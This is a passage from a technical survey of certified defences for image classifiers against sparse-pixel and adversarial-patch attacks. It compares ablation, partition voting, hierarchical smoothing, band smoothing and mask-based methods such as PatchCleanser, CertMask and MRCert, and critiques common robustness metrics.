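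| 104 | 15.2 (35.5) | 10.3 (38.7) | 10 |
| 130 | 12.6 (35.5) | 7.0 (38.7) | 10 |

At 104 pixels, a tenth of the image, ablation is barely better than always giving the same answer, and at 130 it is worse. The partition is still ahead at 130, where it uses 1,024 models that each take a single pixel as input. Their combined vote is correct on 35.5% of unattacked images. Ablation with one visible pixel uses a single network for every position and is correct on 19.6%.

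MNIST reaches this floor sooner. Always answering "1" is right for 11.35% of the test digits. At 40 changed pixels, the partition's best certified accuracy is 13.8% and ablation's is 11.3%. That ablation setting uses three pixels per vote, and its certified accuracy falls only from 12.0% to 11.3% between 20 and 40 changed pixels. With so few pixels per vote, the network has probably learned to answer "1" almost every time.

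### How the usual measures can mislead

A classifier that gives every image the same label looks even better when judged by its mean certified budget. On CIFAR-10, it is right for a tenth of the images and certifies all 1,024 pixels for each of those, so its mean is 102 pixels if failures count as zero. The partition with 115 models is a far better classifier, but its mean must be lower because it can't certify more than 57 pixels for any image.

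Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove the corresponding result for the average certified radius, a common score for Gaussian smoothing. A trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average, and small improvements on easy images raise it sharply. They reached the best known average on CIFAR-10 with training that included discarding hard images. They suggest reporting how p is distributed over the test set instead. For ablation, that distribution and e determine certified accuracy under the simple rule at every k.

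A median certified budget is hard to inflate this way, but it is undefined when standard accuracy is below 50% and unstable just above. For ImageNet with 500 visible pixels, Levine and Feizi classified 211 of 400 photographs correctly (52.75%). The median depends on whether 200 of them have a certificate, so the weakest dozen of the 211 certificates determine it. The median is 0 over all photographs and 63 over the correctly classified ones. The median over all photographs could have been far higher if the network had classified a few percent more of them correctly, and it would have been undefined with 3% fewer.

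Certified accuracy at larger budgets can also rise while the median certified budget falls. When the partition on CIFAR-10 grows from 115 models to 250, the median falls from 13 pixels to 5, but certified accuracy rises from 36.8% to 38.4% at 26 changed pixels and from 8.2% to 25.2% at 52. The better choice of T, the number of models, therefore depends on how many pixels the attacker is likely to change.

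Tables that report the best setting separately for each k, like the CIFAR-10 table above, have the opposite problem, because readers can mistake the results for those of a single classifier. A user has to choose one setting before seeing the attack, and the setting with 12.6% certified accuracy at 130 pixels misclassifies nearly two thirds of unattacked images.

Percentages may also refer to different sets of inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the share of attacks that a classifier resists with its certified accuracy and finds gaps of up to 30 points. The share of attacks resisted covers only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, while certified accuracy also counts wrong answers and abstentions as failures. The paper notes this difference but attributes the size of the gap to its small number of random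 samples. Some of the gap would remain with unlimited samples. For example, a classifier with 80% standard accuracy that resisted every possible attack would score 100% on the first measure and at most 80% on the second.

### Gradual declines, collapses and better networks

Any single setting of ablation or partition voting has a limit on k, beyond which its certified accuracy is zero. Jia and colleagues observed that certified accuracy starts higher with a larger e but reaches zero sooner. The fall is abrupt when each vote uses many pixels. For example, partition voting with 25 models and a plain vote count certifies 25.0% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to 12 pixels and none against changes to 13. When each vote uses few pixels, certified accuracy starts lower and declines gradually. With 250 models and the run-off rule, it starts at 53.5% and falls to 1.9% at 117 pixels, shortly before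 the limit of 125.

Standard accuracy usually declines gradually, both here and under Gaussian noise as σ grows, but it can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the budget. For example, Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 transformers, which add the noise after the first layer, had only 28.9% accuracy with Laplace noise even at the lowest noise level. With Gaussian noise, accuracy fell step by step from 84.8% at the lowest level to 21.6% at the highest.

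Accuracy collapsed because the rule for scaling the first layer shrank the signal to about 4% of the noise. A different rule restored accuracy to 85.5% with the same noise. So a collapse may come from a badly chosen component, and doesn't by itself show that robustness requires losing that much accuracy. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the collapsed model was right on 19.6% of images, exactly the share that belong to the most common class.

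A better base classifier can raise the whole accuracy curve, but by less when each vote contains little information. Yan and colleagues compared two pretrained ImageNet networks after the same noisy first stage and concluded that the stronger one shifts the curve up without changing its shape. This is true at the three lower noise levels, where its lead stays between 3.2 and 3.4 points. At the highest level, the lead shrinks to 0.9 points (51.8% against 50.9%).

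Levine and Feizi's ablation experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. Replacing their 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised accuracy on single masked copies by 1.1 to 1.7 points with 50 or more visible pixels, but didn't improve it with 25. Training choices may matter more than size. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* reports that convolutional networks in an earlier patch defence could have certified significantly more images if training had stopped at the right moment. The ablation networks for CIFAR-10 overfit badly, so they might also benefit from better-timed stopping.

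Another option is to reconstruct the hidden parts of the image before classifying it. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) does this for networks that label every pixel, and finds that stronger reconstruction models raise both standard and certified accuracy. Against scattered changes, the model would have to reconstruct the image from a few percent of its pixels.

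A better network could certify many more pixels on CIFAR-10. With 25 visible pixels, the correct class gets about 65% of the votes on the median image, which certifies six pixels under the simple rule. A network that raised that share to 90% with the same 25 pixels would raise the median certificate to 20 pixels.

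## Attackers who are also limited in the size or the position of their changes

Most sparse certificates assume the attacker can change any k pixels to any values. Many attackers face a second limit. Some must keep their changes faint to avoid notice, and others can only attach a sticker. A proof that uses the second limit has to cover fewer changes, so the classifier can use more of the image.

### Noise on a random selection of pixels

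Suppose the attacker may change at most k pixels, and the whole change may have Euclidean length at most L. Plain Gaussian smoothing uses only the limit on length, and ablation uses only the limit on the number of pixels. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues use both in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*. Their method selects each pixel independently with probability s and adds Gaussian noise only to the selected pixels, which are marked in an extra input channel. The final prediction is the class that the base classifier outputs most often over many such noisy copies.

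The noise covers all k changed pixels with probability sᵏ. In every other copy, at least one changed pixel is visible with its exact value, so the original and attacked images can't both produce that copy. These copies make up a share

Δ = 1 − sᵏ

of the total. As in ablation, the proof assumes that all of these copies vote for the winner and that the attack eliminates them. The winner's other votes, a share p − Δ, come from copies where noise covers every changed pixel. Among those copies, the winner's share is

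p′ = (p − Δ)/(1 − Δ)

On these copies the two images differ only in noisy pixels, so the ordinary Gaussian proof applies with p′ in place of p. The certificate holds if

(1 − Δ) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p′) − L/σ) > 1/2

When s = 1, Δ is zero and the formula reduces to the plain Gaussian one. If the method hides the selected pixels instead of adding noise, the condition becomes p − Δ > 1/2, as in ablation. Other kinds of noise also work, as long as they act independently on each value and already have a certificate.

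Suppose an attacker changes the five-pixel image (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.0, 0.7) by raising the first pixel by 0.3 and the fourth by 0.4, a change of length 0.5. Let s = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95. The noise covers both changed pixels in 81% of copies, so Δ = 0.19 and p′ = 0.76/0.81 = 0.938. After the attack, the winner still has a share of at least Φ(1.54 − 1) = 0.705 of these copies. It therefore keeps at least 0.81 × 0.705 = 57% of all votes, and the certificate holds. The certificate covers every change to two pixels with a length below 0.62.

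### When the noise is worth adding

For the same s and p, hiding the selected pixels gives a stronger certificate than adding noise to them. In the example, ablation would guarantee 76% of the votes whatever the new values were. Adding noise can help only by leaving the base classifier more information, which raises p and standard accuracy.

The table shows the choices for a CIFAR-10 image with k = 3, L = 0.35 and p = 0.99. A change of length 0.35 could shift each of the nine values in three colour pixels by about 12% of its range.

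| Selection probability s | Pixels without noise, on average | Smallest σ for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain Gaussian) | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 51 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 102 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 154 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 205 | 4.6 |

Lowering s to 0.85 leaves 154 pixels intact and less than doubles the noise on the rest. Hammoudeh and Lowd's ablation reached about 84% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 150 visible pixels alone. Here the classifier also receives a moderately noisy version of the other 870. At s = 0.80, the noise is so strong that the selected pixels are effectively hidden.

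The advantage disappears when the attacker can change the pixels completely. Three fully changed colour pixels give a change of length 3, which requires σ to be about 2.4 at s = 0.85. Noise that strong destroys most of the information in the selected pixels, so ablation is the better choice. Gaussian noise is useful against sparse attacks only when the total change is also small.

### Experiments on images and graphs

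Scholten and colleagues tested the hierarchical method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the limit on changed pixels ranging from two to four and the limit on the change's length fixed at 0.4. Plain Gaussian smoothing had higher standard accuracy than ablation but certified fewer images. With suitable settings, the hierarchical method had higher standard accuracy than either and certified more images. A selection probability of 0.85 was among the best, as the table above would suggest.

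To find good settings, the researchers trained 1,000 hierarchical classifiers but only 100 Gaussian ones and 50 ablation ones. Some imbalance is reasonable, because the hierarchical method has two parameters to tune and the others have one each. But when all results come from the same test images, chance can raise the best of 1,000 more than the best of 50 or 100.

The graph experiments don't have this problem, because each method was run with 1,000 settings, each averaged over five data splits. The task was to classify papers in the Cora-ML citation network, where each node has 2,879 binary features. Here k is the number of nodes whose features the attacker can alter. The hierarchical method selects nodes at random and applies the sparsity-aware noise of Bojchevski and colleagues to their features. The baselines either apply that noise to every node or hide all the features of randomly chosen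 nodes. Against an attacker who deletes up to 40 features of one node, the hierarchical method again gave better combinations of standard and certified accuracy. The advantage was greatest when the attacker controlled few nodes but could change many of their features.

The method has the same kind of limit on k as ablation. Even with a perfect base classifier, certification requires sᵏ to be above one half, so s = 0.85 allows at most four changed pixels. Certifying 16 changed pixels would require s above 0.957, which leaves about 44 of a CIFAR-10 image's pixels without noise. If an attacker can change every pixel, s has to be almost 1 and the method becomes plain Gaussian smoothing.

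Scholten and colleagues also note that their proof is looser than necessary for a base classifier that ignores the channel marking the selected pixels, because the proof also covers classifiers that use the marks in the worst possible way. Training with this channel still improved results in some of the graph experiments.

### A patch touches few vertical bands

A limit on position helps more than a limit on size, because it lets each vote use many more pixels. Levine and Feizi's patch defence, band smoothing, shows the base classifier one vertical band of the image and hides the rest. On CIFAR-10, each band is four pixels wide. It can start at any of the 32 columns and wraps around at the edge, so there are 32 bands.

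A 5 × 5 patch touches only the bands that start in one of the patch's five columns or the three columns before them, so it can alter at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 votes. As in partition voting, each altered vote can shrink the winner's lead by two, so the certificate holds if the winner leads by at least 16, or 17 if the runner-up would win a tie.

Each band contains 128 pixels. To guarantee that 25 scattered pixels affect no more than a quarter of the votes, ablation could show only 11 pixels at a time. The pixels in a band are also adjacent, so the classifier can recognise edges and textures.

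The guarantee depends on the changed pixels being close together. A single pixel lies in four bands, so five well-spaced pixels can alter 20 votes, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. Two 5 × 5 patches can alter 16 votes, so only a unanimous vote could be certified against them.

With only 32 bands, the classifier can check them all instead of estimating p from a sample. The certificate is then exact, with no error rate α, and takes 32 model runs instead of the 10,000 to 100,000 used for ablation. On CIFAR-10 validation images, Levine and Feizi certified 50.4% against a 5 × 5 patch with random sampling and 57.4% by checking every band.

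The exact count also makes it easy to let the base classifier abstain on a band or vote for several classes. On MNIST, where many bands contain no part of the digit, this raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%, but it made little difference on CIFAR-10.

Square blocks are an alternative to bands. A 12 × 12 block contains 144 pixels, and a 5 × 5 patch touches a quarter of all such blocks, the same share as for bands. Bands certified slightly more CIFAR-10 images than blocks of any size tested. Bands also need far fewer model runs than blocks, which have 1,024 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image.

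### What the assumption about shape is worth

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared band smoothing with methods that protect against scattered changes and with BagCert, a patch defence by Metzen and Yatsura that is less sensitive to the patch's shape. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The last two columns cover the eight rectangle shapes with 24 pixels, from 1 × 24 to 24 × 1.

| Method | 5 × 5 square | 24 pixels, worst shape | 24 pixels, best shape |
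|---|---|---|---|
| BagCert | 60.0 | 43.1 | 60.2 |
| Band smoothing | 57.7 | 0.0 | 72.7 |
| Partition voting, 180 models | 41.0 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Improved ablation | 36.4 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Original ablation | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

Band smoothing works best against a vertical line one pixel wide, which touches only four bands. A horizontal line of 24 pixels touches 27 bands, so the winning class would need a lead of 54 votes when there are only 32, one per band. No image can therefore be certified against the horizontal line, even though it has one pixel fewer than the square.

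Partition voting certifies 41.6% of images against changes to any 24 pixels, whether they form a line, several patches or no pattern. Because it covers all these cases, its certified accuracy against the square is about 17 points lower than band smoothing's.

The loss in standard accuracy is larger. Band smoothing correctly classifies 83.8% of unattacked images, while a partition with 185 models, almost the same number as in the table, correctly classifies 56.4%.

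### Covering the patch with a mask

Newer patch defences hide a small part of the image and show the classifier the rest. *PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), uses a set of masks placed so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The certificate requires the classifier to give the correct answer on the clean image under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself.

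To classify an image that may contain a patch, the method first applies each mask separately. If all the answers agree, they must be correct, because one of the masks covers the patch. If they disagree, the method takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and combines it with every other mask. It accepts that answer if it stays the same under every second mask. It can't accept a wrong answer this way, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. If the first mask covers the patch, every second answer is correct.

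This method certifies far larger patches than band smoothing does. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, compared the two on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. A vision transformer with *PatchCleanser* certified 62.1% of images, with a standard accuracy of 83.9%, while band smoothing certified 14.0%, with a standard accuracy of 44.4%. Part of the difference comes from *PatchCleanser*'s stronger network. At 224 × 224 pixels, such a patch contains about 1,000 pixels, whereas ablation's median certified budget on ImageNet is 16 scattered pixels.

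Masks don't work against scattered changes. Even a mask that hides half the image covers only about one in 65,000 possible choices of 16 pixels. Covering every choice would take at least 65,000 masks, and the second round would involve about two billion pairs of masks.

The base classifier must also classify masked images correctly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied *PatchCleanser* to two networks trained on ordinary traffic-sign images. With these networks, *PatchCleanser* certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of test images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while standard accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The results come from 2,000 test images and one training run per setting.

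### A single round of masks

*CertMask* replaces the two rounds with one, in which six masks cover each possible patch position. If the answers disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the method returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most frequent class. The table shows the reported results for vision transformers, in percent, with images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels where necessary.

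| Dataset and share of image covered by the patch | *PatchCleanser*, standard | *PatchCleanser*, certified | *CertMask*, standard | *CertMask*, reported as certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 84.1 | 66.4 | 84.1 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet, 2% | 83.9 | 62.1 | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| ImageNet, 3% | 83.8 | 59.0 | 84.5 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 99.0 | 94.3 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.7 | 89.1 | 98.8 | 96.4 |

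The *CertMask* figures should not count as certified accuracy. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch position, but not that the voting rule then returns the right class. Suppose the classifier correctly answers "cat" under the six masks that cover the patch. The patch is at least partly visible under every other mask, so a worst-case attacker controls those answers. If the attacker makes one of them "cat" and the rest "dog", "cat" appears seven times and the rule returns "dog".

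Counting the same votes differently would not fix this, because the attacker could make the classifier output "bird" for six masks over a different position and "dog" for all the remaining ones. The votes would then be equally consistent with a patched picture of a cat and a patched picture of a bird. The second round in *PatchCleanser* resolves this ambiguity.

The single round isn't necessarily faster either. The paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for a 32 × 32 patch at the settings used on ImageNet, while *PatchCleanser* needed 666 model runs per image in the traffic-sign experiments.

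### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

A *PatchCleanser* certificate applies to a clean image and guarantees that the defence would return the same answer after an attack. A system in use may receive images that already contain a patch. If the attack succeeds, the network misclassifies the unmasked image but classifies it correctly when a mask covers the patch. Because these answers disagree, the attacked image can't receive a certificate, even if the defence recovers the right class.

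*MRCert* can certify some of these images. If the input contains one patch, it differs from the clean image only within that patch. A proof that no further patch can change the answer therefore shows that the clean image would get the same answer. The proof has to cover images with two patches, so the method applies up to four masks at once.

The table compares it with *PatchCURE*, a successor to *PatchCleanser*, on 224 × 224 pixel images. The last column gives the share of clean images that are classified correctly and would still receive a certificate after any single-patch attack. All figures are percentages.

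| Dataset and patch | *PatchCURE*, certified | *MRCert*, certified | *MRCert*, certified even after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 | 63.5 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 53.4 | 39.5 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 × 16 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 80.9 | 67.4 | 28.2 |

The stronger guarantee hardly affects standard accuracy, which is 81.3% on ImageNet for both patch sizes and about 98% on CIFAR-10. But it lowers ordinary certified accuracy, especially for the larger patch.

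The paper also reports a test on 500 ImageNet images attacked with real 16 × 16 patches. Among the patched images that the undefended network got wrong, *MRCert* returned the correct class with a certificate for 35.1%, and *PatchCURE* did so for none. With 32 × 32 patches, the undefended network got every image wrong, and *MRCert* certified the correct class for 24.8%.
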